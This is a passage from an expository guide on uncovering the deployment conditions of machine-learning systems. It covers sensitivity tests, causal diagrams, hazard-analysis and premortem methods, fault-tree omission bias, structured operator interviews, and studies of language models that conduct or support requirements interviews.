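Testing with digitally edited photographs would have missed this, because darkening a bright picture doesn't add the longer smear or the grain that real cameras produce in poor light. The model may therefore seem more reliable than it is. Glare is even harder to imitate, so to test reflective wrapping, the developer wraps 50 damaged parcels in plastic film and sends them under the real camera with a lamp at several angles. Suppose the model misses tears wherever a reflection falls on them and flags some undamaged parcels because the film has creases.

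Testing by hand becomes slow when there are many features to combine. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, describe a way to search for failures automatically and try it on a simulated car with automatic braking. In the car, a learned model detects pedestrians and a conventional controller applies the brakes. The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules for combining people, surroundings and behaviour into scenarios. An evolutionary algorithm then used the grammar to generate scenarios, favouring those in which the car hit somebody, braked late or braked for no reason.

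They also varied some factors while holding others fixed. With weather and clothing contrast fixed, the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. In 50 percent fog, it consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late, though there were only five runs for each. The detector, YOLOv5, is old, and a newer model might have different weaknesses.

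Bennaceur and colleagues discarded failures that occurred outside the conditions the system was meant for. They treated extreme fog as outside those conditions but counted 50 percent fog as plausible. An operator could help with such decisions, since someone who drives a route every November knows how thick the fog gets. But no operators took part in the study, and the researchers did not compare their process with any other.

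An automatic search of this kind can also test only the conditions its grammar can express. The researchers say the grammar would need to be extended to include a dog entering the road, for example. A failure can still suggest a factor that nobody listed. When the car failed to brake properly for an adult at short distance, the researchers suspected background clutter and revised their assumptions about what makes a pedestrian visible.

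### Causal diagrams

Sensitivity tests tell the developer about the model's input, while the operator knows about the depot. A causal diagram connects them. The developer draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, beginning with something in the workplace and ending with an error. For the invented parcel camera, three of the paths might be:

- lamps off → less light → longer exposure → motion blur → missed tear
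- late lorry → supervisor speeds up the belt → motion blur → missed tear
- plastic film, with low sun through the loading door → glare → missed tear or false alarm

If you follow the arrows backwards from the error, you reach conditions that people at the depot would recognise. A loader knows whether the lamps are on, for example, but not the camera's exposure time.

The diagram also helps with conditions that occur together. Suppose the night shift switches off half the lamps and also handles most of the clothing, which comes in plastic bags. The depot's records would then show more missed damage in dim light even if the bags caused most of it. Statisticians call a common cause like the night shift a confounder. A developer that asked only about lighting might fix the lighting and still see missed damage, so it should also ask what else is different at night.

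Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, use these diagrams to work out what training data a model needs. Their method relies on a standard factorisation:

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ p(Xᵢ | PAᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ. The formula splits the overall pattern of the data into one term for each variable, given its direct causes. For the parcel camera, one term describes how often the hall is dim, and another describes how light and belt speed produce blur. If a new depot has the same camera but a darker hall, the first term changes while the second stays the same, so the developer can reuse its measurements of blur and only needs to ask the operator about the light.

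Two Siemens engineers and two academic researchers tried the method in three workshops in 2022, using a prototype that detects cooling faults in electric motors from sensor readings. They drew on what the engineers knew, writing down one mechanism at a time and adding it to the diagram. They then looked for paths that could link a cooling fault to the model's answer for the wrong reason. Finally, they checked that the diagram had no loops and that they could measure the variables they needed.

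A broken fan blade can cut the airflow, which causes a cooling fault, and it also makes the motor vibrate. A model could therefore learn to treat vibration as a sign of a cooling fault, even though some mechanical faults cause vibration without affecting cooling. The group concluded that the training data must include motors that vibrate but cool normally, and that the model must not classify on vibration alone. The surrounding temperature was another problem because the sensor sits outside the motor, so the group also required data from different surrounding temperatures and an extra sensor to record them.

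The diagram also implies that vibration is unrelated to the surrounding temperature. If the two start to rise and fall together at some factory, an assumption behind the diagram may be false there, and the developer can ask the people who run the motors what connects vibration and temperature.

Heyn and colleagues call their paper a vision and did not test whether a model built to these requirements works better. They also leave open how to tell when a diagram includes enough knowledge. All the knowledge in this one came from the company's engineers, and a maintenance worker might have added an arrow for a relationship the engineers didn't know about.

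### Turning a sensitivity into a question

A good question asks about something the operator can see or count, and doesn't require them to judge whether it matters. It also helps to name a recent period, because "usually" invites the smooth account that people give of a habitual task. For the invented parcel camera, the three sensitivities could become these questions:

| Sensitivity | Bad wording | Good wording |
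|---|---|---|
| Light | Is the lighting adequate? | Which lamps over the belt were off at any time last week, and on which shifts? |
| Motion blur | Do you have problems with motion blur? | How many seconds does a parcel take to travel the 5 metres before the camera? Please time ten parcels now and ten in your busiest hour. |
| Reflective wrapping | Do you handle any unusual parcels? | Of the next 100 parcels, how many have plastic film, shiny tape or a plastic bag on the outside? |

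The supervisor will probably say the lighting is adequate, because people can read labels in light too dim for the camera. "Motion blur" is the developer's term, and the parcels look sharp to anyone standing beside the belt. A loader who handles plastic bags every night has no reason to call them "unusual".

Before asking, the developer should decide which answers would cause concern. For example, a parcel that takes 5 seconds to cover the 5 metres is moving at the speed in the training data, but one that takes 2.5 seconds is moving twice as fast, and the model will miss 18 percent of the damage. Without a limit set in advance, a worrying answer is easy to dismiss, as happened with the Israeli data on the Patriot.

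Precise questions can be too narrow. The question about lamps would miss a loading door that lets in the evening sun, so the developer should follow it with an open question, such as "What else changes the light at the camera during the day?"

### Widening the list with other people

Sensitivity tests and causal diagrams cover only the features a developer thinks to vary. Engineers and project managers use group exercises to find what one person would overlook, and these work better when someone from the depot takes part.

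Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for process plants. A team goes through a design part by part, states what each part should do, and combines that intention with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "late" and "other than". The team then discusses whether and how each combination could happen. In the invented depot, the camera might be meant to photograph the whole parcel. Combined with "part of", this becomes a camera that photographs only part of a parcel. That could happen if two parcels overlap, so the developer asks how often parcels touch or overlap under the camera.

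System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, comes from Nancy Leveson at MIT and treats accidents as problems of control. The team draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they get. It then considers how each control action could be unsafe: somebody might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. At the depot, one control action is a worker removing a flagged parcel. If the worker acts too late, the parcel goes down the chute even if the model flagged it correctly. The developer therefore asks how far past the camera that worker stands and who does the job during breaks.

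The premortem needs less preparation. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed, and the team members explain what did go wrong rather than what might. Each person writes down reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons are recorded. At the invented depot, the leader might say that it is February and the company has switched the camera off. If a loader writes that nobody wiped the lens over Christmas, the developer can ask every depot who cleans the lens and when they last did it.

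Writing on their own may also help people raise things they would rather not say. Klein describes a military project to build algorithms for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. *The premortem*, a review of the research, traces the main claim for them to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on "prospective hindsight", or imagining that an event has already happened. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might occur. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, yet Klein's article describes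 the result as a 30 percent improvement in identifying reasons correctly. A premortem could therefore give a developer a longer list of reasons for failure that is no more useful.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016), described in the same review, ran the experiment closest to the developer's task. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel that did not know which method each team had used found that the premortem teams produced significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the real case behind the scenario. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, but it comes from one scenario, and the experiment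 did not compare premortems with HAZOP or STPA.

Other studies measured what teams did or how confident they felt:

- For *Improving Planning*, 52 army cadets worked in teams through six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of them and a standard military method for the rest. *Premortem light*, which tested a short version in the same way, reports better plans and fewer errors with no increase in overall time.
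- Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown. According to *The premortem*, imagining failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons.
- Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students, compared with those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly.

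Lower confidence may persuade a team to keep looking, but it doesn't show that the team has found the right conditions.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found that imagining failure has a side effect developers should take seriously. In four studies, 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they tended to blame things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

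This is only partly a problem for a developer, because the weather is a valid deployment condition. But if people at work behave the same way, a supervisor will readily blame the late lorries and fail to mention the dirty lens. The developer should ask separately about the depot's own routines, in a way that doesn't sound like an accusation.

Developers can also ask a language model to suggest conditions. This takes little effort, and they can run a sensitivity test on each suggestion. But the model has no information about which lamps a particular depot switches off at night, so its suggestions are only a source of questions for operators.

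### How a prepared list can hide conditions

The developer now has a list, but the list can itself cause omissions. The classic evidence is an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The one in the experiment covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with three of the named branches missing, and the instructions told them that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

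If these students had allowed for what was missing, their "all other" figure would have absorbed the shares of the missing branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages:

| Cause of the starting failure | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
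| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other" should have been | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The 46.8 percent is the original 7.8 percent plus the shares of the three branches that the researchers removed. The students gave 14 percent and spread most of the difference across the branches they could see.

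Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did only slightly better. Sixteen of them saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and put 21.5 percent under "all other". Based on the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, the figure should have been 44.1 percent. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

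Suppose the developer of the invented parcel camera sends each depot a questionnaire about light, belt speed and wrapping that ends with "Is there anything else we should know?" A supervisor may answer "no" more because the form looks complete than because the depot has no other relevant conditions. The comparison with the students isn't exact, because they were dividing up percentages and weren't asked to name what was missing. But experienced people can clearly look at half a list without feeling that much is missing.

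Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They found that causes missing from the tree came to mind less easily, and that uncertainty about which category a cause belonged to made the problem worse. A dirty lens could cause that uncertainty at the depot. A supervisor might think of it as part of "light", see that the form already has a question about light, and not mention the lens.

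The obvious remedy is to break "anything else" into parts. Support theory, which the psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed, predicts that this should help. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, so the probability they give to A, as against everything else, is

P(A, Ā) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(Ā))

where s is the support that each description brings to mind. "Something else" brings little to mind. Naming particular possibilities raises s(Ā), and people then take the alternative more seriously.

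Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tried this on 32 people trained to plan searches for lost hikers and hunters. They had planned about 26 searches on average. Hill showed them a map with a marked search area and asked how likely a missing hunter was to be inside it or somewhere else. Half then considered five routes by which the hunter could have left the area, and their average estimate for "somewhere else" rose from 19 to 22 percent. The others considered five segments of the search area, and their average estimate fell from 16 to 14 percent.

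The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the changes were small. Only 11 of the 32 planners gave a higher estimate to the possibility they had just broken down into parts. The result for the group that studied the search area suggests a risk for developers, because working carefully through the conditions already on a list may make people slightly more confident that it is complete.

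Instead of ending the form with "anything else", developers can ask separately about cleaning, repairs, breaks, new staff, bad weather and the busiest week of the year. They can take headings from published lists for describing an operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed to work in. MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024), a list of questions for teams building AI systems, pairs open questions with real examples. One question is how people or the surroundings might behave in a way the AI can't adapt to, and its example is a security robot that collided with a toddler who ran across its path.

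MITRE asks teams to resist marking an item "Not Applicable" and to look for an analogy instead. For example, an item about toddlers could lead a team to ask whether a loader at a parcel depot might reach across the belt while the camera is taking a picture.

Even a longer list will reflect only what its writers thought of. The developer should therefore ask operators to describe a recent shift in their own words before showing them the list, then use it to ask about anything they didn't mention.

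## Interviewing operators

Sensitivity tests and causal diagrams give a developer a list of conditions to ask about, but only people at the site can say which of them hold there. Interviewing them is a good way to find out.

The sample questions in this section come from an invented case in which a hospital plans to install a model that flags urgent chest X-rays so that doctors read those before the others.

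### Whom to interview

The developer's first contact is usually a manager, who can explain why the hospital wants the system, who will use it and what the written procedure says. A manager is a worse source for what happens at night. In the invented hospital, the head of radiology says that patients stand in front of the detector in the main X-ray room, which is true of the day shift. The night staff know that the main room closes for cleaning at 1 a.m., after which they wheel a portable machine to the wards and X-ray patients in bed. If the model was trained mostly on standing patients, the developer needs to know this, but the head of radiology has no reason to think of it.

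Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a guide to interviewing experts for management researchers, want to study "work as it is, rather than work as it is imagined". For a developer, that means interviewing people who see different parts of the work:

| Person | What they may know | A first question |
|---|---|---|
| Night or weekend worker | What changes when fewer rooms and colleagues are available | What do you do differently once the day staff have gone home? |
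| Worker at another site | Which habits are local | What surprised you when you last covered a shift at the main hospital? |
| Maintenance engineer | Faults, replaced parts and settings that drift | What have you replaced or adjusted on these machines this year? |
| Newcomer | Oddities that colleagues no longer notice | What did somebody have to show you because the manual didn't cover it? |
| Recent leaver | Problems that current staff may not want to raise | What did you do every week that wasn't in the procedure? |

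Some companies appoint an IT specialist to deal with software suppliers, which makes the conversation easier but may keep the developer from hearing about the workplace. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi held 34 practice interviews with people who brought ideas for new software products. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and art history, and seven were software engineers. When the interviewer failed to understand something a field expert said, the exchange revealed unstated facts about the field 61 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the software engineers. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers tended to propose consumer products, which are less tied to a workplace.

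Field experts have gaps in their knowledge too. One mechanical engineer described a new rule on buying components, but some discussion revealed that the engineer did not know what the rule said. The interviewer would have needed to ask another person or read the rule. It therefore makes sense to ask everyone who else would know about particular facts, with questions such as "Who decides when the room closes?"

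### What an open account leaves out

The interviewer explains what the interview is for and then asks an open question, such as "Please take me through your last night shift, from when you arrived until you went home." For about the next ten minutes, the interviewer mostly listens and notes points to return to. The developer can then learn what the operator considers worth mentioning before the developer's own questions influence the account.

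It will also be incomplete, and two studies of surgeons give an idea of how incomplete. For the first, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons as they carried out a colonoscopy and taught it to a junior doctor who was watching. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory and, in a third stage, answered detailed questions based on the film. From the answers, the team, which included the education researcher Richard Clark, drew up a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decision points. They then counted how many the surgeons had mentioned while teaching:

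| Surgeon | Steps where the surgeon said what to do | Steps where the surgeon said how to do it | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A good teacher might leave out details on purpose to avoid overloading a beginner. Partly to check for this, the researchers used the second stage to ask the surgeons whether their teaching had been complete and what they might have omitted, which is close to asking "Is there anything else?" The researchers report that the surgeons still could not give every step, but they did not score this second account separately, so the study can't show how much the surgeons added when asked.

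The list of steps came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so anything that did not come up in those interviews was also missing from the list. Sullivan and colleagues included more surgeons in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the operation on film. In later interviews, they first described it unprompted and then moved on to cues. Three more surgeons helped the researchers build a reference list of 46 steps.

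While teaching, the experts explained how to perform an action only 13 percent of the time. On average, they left out 71 percent of the clinical knowledge steps (10 of 14), 51 percent of the action steps (14 of 27) and 73 percent of the decision steps (3.6 of 5), so they mentioned about 40 percent of the full list. They did little better in the unprompted part of the interview, at 44 percent (20 of 46). Cued questions raised this to 66 percent (31 of 46), which still left a third of the steps missing.

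With only three experts, the exact percentages could easily have come out differently. The cues always followed the unprompted description, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. The omissions may also have been larger than the figures show, because the reference list included only steps that somebody had put into words. It would leave out any step that every surgeon performs without thinking.

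The percentages also don't carry over directly to a hospital's deployment conditions. An operation has a fixed order, which helps people remember what comes next, while facts about rooms and machines have no such order. The surgeons were also experienced, willing to talk and told to be thorough, so a radiographer at the end of a night shift is unlikely to give a developer a fuller account.

### Going back over one incident

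The cued part of those interviews is a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview methods for recovering the steps, signs and decisions that experts leave out when they describe their work. Brown and colleagues contrast it with the older critical incident technique, in which people reconstruct what they did during an incident. Cognitive task analysis also starts from difficult incidents, but uses them to find out what the person noticed, expected and considered.

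Brown and colleagues advise researchers who mainly want to describe a task to choose something like the older technique instead. That advice may not suit a developer, even though a developer needs facts about a hospital and not a theory of how radiographers think, because the things people notice and act on are often deployment conditions. An operator who has little to say when asked "What are the conditions like?" can often describe them when asked "What did you see?"

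The best-known version for this purpose is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, who also devised the premortem, developed with colleagues in the 1980s. The interviewer picks one real incident that the person handled and goes over it several times, with different questions on each pass. In the invented hospital, it might go like this:

| Pass | Sample question | What the radiographer adds |
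|---|---|---|
| Story | Can you tell me about a recent night when the X-rays gave you trouble? | Three pictures came out badly and a doctor complained. |
| Timeline | Let me repeat that with times. When did you start using the portable machine? | Just after one, when the main room closed for cleaning. |
| Details | What did you see that told you the first picture was no good? | The patient had slid down the bed, and a tube lay across the chest. |
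| What if | What would have been different at two in the afternoon? | The patient would have stood up in the main room, and someone would have moved the tube. |

The first answer contains nothing the developer could test. By the end, the developer has learned that night X-rays come from a different machine, that the patients are lying down and that tubes may cover part of the picture. The radiographer could have reported these facts at the start, but had no reason to include them in a story about a doctor's complaint.

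During the first pass, the interviewer should let the person finish without interrupting. The second pass puts the events in order and exposes gaps, such as an hour in which apparently nothing happened. The third pass should produce most of the new facts, so it deserves the most time. For each point where the person acted or decided not to, the interviewer asks what they could see and hear, what they expected to happen next, and how they knew that something was wrong. In the last pass, it helps to ask what a new colleague would have missed, because people find it easier to list a beginner's mistakes than to describe their own skill.

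All this takes time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that they spent about 30 hours analyzing colonoscopy, and cite a figure of 30 to 35 hours of work per hour of expertise, even for trained analysts. A developer doesn't need a complete account of how to take an X-ray, and one or two incidents per person may be enough.

People remember incidents that caused them trouble, so the method misses conditions that have never bothered anyone but may still make a learned model fail. If the portable machine prints a small label in the corner of every picture, no radiographer will have a story about it. The interviewer needs another way to learn about such details.

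### Cues for topics nobody has raised

At this point the interviewer brings out the developer's list, crosses off what the operator has already covered and asks about the rest. "Is there anything else we should know?" is a poor way to do this. It leaves operators to search their memory without saying where to look, and to judge what matters to a model they have never seen. A cue gives them somewhere to look and leaves the judging to the developer:

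| Open invitation | Cue |
|---|---|
| Is there anything else about nights? | Which rooms and machines can't you use after midnight? |
| Is there anything else about the equipment? | When did someone last restart the portable machine, and why? |
| Do you see any unusual patients? | Think of your last five patients. Which of them couldn't stand up? |
| Do the pictures look normal? | Here is one of the pictures we trained the model on. What is different about the ones you took last night? |

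The last cue uses an object, which helps when neither side has words for the difference. The radiographer may point to the empty corner of the developer's picture and say that their own pictures always have a label there. Examples from elsewhere work in a similar way. A developer might say, "At another hospital, staff left the machine running for days. What happens here?" An example can also suggest an answer, so "What happens here?" is safer than "Do you do that too?", to which a tired person can just say yes.

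Even with a good cue, a badly worded question can get a poor answer. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) lists 28 mistakes interviewers make, collected from 14 publications. Several concern wording, such as asking long questions, using jargon or mixing several subjects in one question. Another mistake is asking people for solutions. An interviewer who asks the radiographer "What should the model do about tubes?" is inviting them to design software. It would be better to ask "How often is there a tube across the chest?", because the radiographer sees this every night.

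The same researchers examined 146 follow-up questions from 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Nearly half of the questions (71) depended on nothing that either person had just said, and 98 percent depended on at most the previous four turns of conversation. These interviewers hardly ever went back to a remark from ten minutes earlier, which is why notes from the open account are useful. If the radiographer said in passing, "that was before the room closed", the interviewer can use the notes to ask half an hour later what closes, when, and who decides.

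After the cues come exceptions and workarounds, the things people do when the normal way fails or takes too long. "Do you ever break the procedure?" sounds like an accusation. These questions assume that exceptions are normal:

- What do you do when the portable machine's battery runs out halfway through a round?
- Where do the pictures go when the network is down, and what happens when it comes back?
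- Most hospitals have a quick way to register an emergency patient. What is yours?
- If you were on holiday, what would your replacement get wrong on the first night?

For each workaround, the interviewer should ask how often it happens and what it does to the data. Suppose that, at the busiest moments, staff register unconscious patients with a date of birth of 1 January 1900 and correct it the next day. Everyone in the department knows to ignore the date, but a model that uses age will process these patients as more than 120 years old. Before asking about workarounds, the interviewer should settle who will see the answers, since some could get people into trouble.

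### When the interviewer misunderstands

Interviewers usually see their own confusion as a weakness and try to hide it. Ferrari and colleagues argue that it is one of the best signs that the other person has left something out. In their 34 interviews, the same interviewer, one of the researchers, marked every remark that seemed unclear or turned out to mean something else, 232 in all. They sorted the remarks into categories:

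| Category | What happens | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unclarity, no meaning | The interviewer can't make sense of the words | An art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method", which the interviewer had never heard of |
| Unclarity, poor fit | The words make sense but clash with what the interviewer believes | A customer mentioned fines for bad recycling, and the interviewer thought there were none |
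| Multiple understanding | Two meanings are both plausible | "Areas" could have meant places or subjects |
| Incorrect disambiguation, detected | The interviewer picks the wrong meaning but senses a problem | A player could "create" a game character, which meant gradually turning into one through exercise |
| Incorrect disambiguation, undetected | The interviewer picks the wrong meaning and carries on | A baby swing should "change", which the interviewer took to mean its speed and the customer meant its direction |

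A sixth possibility is correct disambiguation, in which a listener chooses the right meaning without noticing the others. People do this constantly, for example when they hear that someone went to the bank to open an account. For that reason, the researchers could not observe it.

In interviews with field experts, the most common problems were words the interviewer did not understand (30 percent) and conflicts with what the interviewer believed about the field (21 percent). These conflicts are especially useful to a developer. In the recycling interview, the interviewer was surprised to learn that the customer's town puts bins inside apartment blocks and fines residents who misuse them. The customer had no reason to explain this because everyone in the town knows it. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the interviewer had a false statement in K, the set of assumptions about the environment, and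 only noticed it because of the surprise.

A question based on a false assumption can also reveal a condition the operator hasn't mentioned. The art historian wanted software that would link paintings to their painters using pictures from photo libraries. When the interviewer asked whether the pictures were in JPG or TIFF format, the historian asked whether this was important, then said that there was no digital archive. Many of the pictures existed only on paper. The historian had known this but hadn't thought it relevant.

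By the researchers' count, all but 4 percent of the misunderstandings with field experts and 9 percent of those with software engineers revealed something new. These figures need caution because the three researchers decided among themselves both what counted as a misunderstanding and what it had revealed. They describe the work as a vision and ask readers not to treat the numbers as proof. They also didn't count the unstated facts that came out in other ways, so we can't tell from the interviews whether misunderstandings are a better source of such facts than, for example, cues.

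An interviewer who is puzzled should say so and explain why, for example by telling a radiographer, "I thought patients stood up for a chest X-ray. When don't they?" The operator then knows which piece of common knowledge the interviewer lacks. This works only if the operator has already said something connected to the missing fact. If the radiographer never mentions beds or the portable machine, the interviewer has no reason to ask.

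Misunderstandings are dangerous when they go undetected, because both people leave the interview satisfied. The researchers recorded such misunderstandings for 7 percent of field experts' unclear remarks and 1 percent of software engineers', but they could count only those that a later remark exposed. For example, the interviewer learned about the baby swing when the customer later described a sequence of three movements in one direction and two in another.

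An interviewer can invite corrections by ending with a summary in different words from the operator's: "So between one o'clock and the morning, every chest X-ray comes from the portable machine, and every patient is lying down. What have I got wrong?" The radiographer might reply that patients in the emergency department still stand, because that department has its own room. The summary should state times, places and numbers, since a vague one is easy to agree with. Asking what is wrong also makes it easier for the operator to disagree than asking "Is that right?" If two shifts give conflicting corrections, the interviewer should record both, since both may be true.

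### Interviews that language models conduct or support

Interviewing every shift at every site takes skilled interviewers a lot of time, and several research groups have tried using language models for some of the work. The models have been better at asking sensible questions than at finding unstated facts, and few of the people interviewed were describing their own jobs.

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built a chatbot on GPT-4o and had it conduct 33 typed interviews. The interviewees were mostly computer science students playing the owner of a hair salon or of a group of ski resorts. One version of the chatbot had three sentences of instructions, and the other had a detailed guide to interviewing. The version with short instructions did better at finding requirements, drawing out 60.9 percent of them fully and 12.8 percent partly. Reviewers found about as many mistakes in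 the chatbot's interviews as other reviewers had found in 18 interviews conducted by students with some training.

This is a respectable result for a simple chatbot, but the students had just read a description of the business that contained the answers. They had no long-standing habits that they might forget to mention, and no colleagues to protect. The study therefore tests whether the chatbot covers the expected subjects, which is easier than drawing out facts that people consider too ordinary to mention.

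Two things the chatbot did would cause problems in a hospital. When interviewees seemed short of time or interest, it quickly ended the conversation, sometimes without giving a summary or asking whom else to interview. When one interviewee wasn't sure how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, the chatbot wrote out the steps itself. That may help someone imagine a new product, but if a tired radiographer accepted the chatbot's plausible description of a night shift in the same way, the developer would record the chatbot's guess as the operator's testimony.

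Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *ReqElicitGym*. They removed 632 details from 101 complete website descriptions and had seven language models interview a simulated customer to recover them. The customer, also a language model, revealed a detail only when asked a relevant question. The best interviewer, DeepSeek V3.2, recovered 32 percent of the missing details, and none of the others recovered more than 20 percent. GPT-5.2 recovered 13 percent, though it used almost all of its 20 permitted turns in nearly every interview. The models each recovered about 1 percent or less of the details about visual style, apparently because they hardly ever asked about it.

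These models were newer than the one in *LLMREI* but scored much lower, so the difference probably comes from the tests. The students could volunteer information, while the simulated customer only answered what it was asked. Operators who leave out whatever seems ordinary are more like the simulated customer. Current models may do better than these seven, but the comparison suggests checking how any interviewer, human or AI, copes with someone who only answers the question.

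The models also rarely asked for clarification. GPT-5.2 asked 23 clarifying questions and 414 that explored something new. Only 4 percent of the clarifying questions brought out a missing detail, compared with 22 percent of the others. This is at most weak evidence against Ferrari and colleagues' view of misunderstandings, because the simulated customer gave short answers based on a fixed list of details and had no town, ward or jargon of its own to be unclear about.

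A prepared list of topics helps an interviewer recover missing details. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a model a three-level tree of topics, drawn from earlier website projects, from which to choose its next question. On the same 101 websites, this improved the share of missing details recovered by up to 33 percent over earlier methods. To save time, after several "no" answers under one heading, the program asks whether any needs remain there and drops the heading if the customer says no. This would be risky for a deployment, because the final check amounts to asking "Is there anything else?", and an operator who wrongly says no would get no more cues on that subject.

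Other groups keep a human interviewer and let the model help. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o extracts from real interviews and had it write the next question. Online raters found its questions about as relevant, clear and informative as the ones the interviewers had asked. In a second experiment, the model and a human analyst each wrote questions to avoid a particular mistake, such as failing to clear up a contradiction. Raters preferred the model's question in 87 of 128 pairs, or 68 percent. Nobody put the newly written questions to an interviewee, so the study can't show what information they would have brought out.

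Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, tested a system that writes the interviewer's script, tracks which topics have been covered and suggests follow-up questions. They tested it live, in 43 interviews between graduate students. The interviewees talked about types of app they used themselves, which makes them more like real operators than students playing a salon owner. Twenty-one interviewers used the system and had no training. The other 22 had an hour of training and wrote their own scripts.

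| Average per interview | With the AI system | With training only |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions | 33.7 | 16.3 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Questions neither in the script nor following up an answer | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Interviewers who used the system covered fewer subjects in more depth. The study can't show what caused this difference, because the two groups also differed in training and the system's scripts contained fewer topics. The interviewers liked the topic tracker best. They used only 28 of the 140 suggested questions word for word, partly because suggestions often arrived after the conversation had moved on. The last row of the table is the most relevant to unreported conditions, and the two groups' results there were practically the same. Singhal and colleagues warn against assuming that such a system teaches people when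 to leave the script.

They also removed any topic that the interviewer rated as unfamiliar. That made sense for a study of well-known apps, but a developer should keep those topics, because it most needs the operator's help with the subjects it knows least about.

Adapting questions to the interviewee carries a similar risk. In *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs*, Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026) tested an automated interviewer with 246 participants. The system estimates each person's expertise from their answers, including their use of technical terms and the depth of their reasoning, and makes its questions simpler or harder to match. Its estimate matched the separately reported level of expertise 78.9 percent of the time, and participants rated their satisfaction at 4.38, apparently out of 5. Neither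 figure measures how many facts the interviews missed. A porter who moves patients every night might speak plainly, get a low rating and receive only easy questions. The system also rejects questions that are too similar in meaning to earlier ones, which could interfere with the critical decision method, where the interviewer goes over one event several times. The model runs on the researchers' own computers, which would suit a hospital well because the answers need not go to an outside company.

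A model that interviews people by text can't notice a pause, a change of tone or a glance at a colleague. Korn and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation and would leave sensitive or complex interviews to humans. A model that listens to speech might notice the pause, but it still wouldn't see the handwritten note taped to the portable machine, so it wouldn't ask who wrote it. Korn and colleagues suggest using chatbots for a first round of interviews with many people, so that human interviewers can concentrate on whatever needs more attention. For a developer with 40 sites, this seems sensible, provided someone reads the transcripts for puzzling remarks and follows up with the people who made them.

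Some researchers hope to recover knowledge that no single employee can supply. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), a language model went from one simulated employee to the next, collecting pieces of a description that had spread through a company. It recovered 94.9 percent of the description, often without reaching the person the knowledge came from. Human interviewers can also benefit from following a fact from person to person. But the simulated employees already held the pieces in words, and the trial with real employees had not yet taken place.

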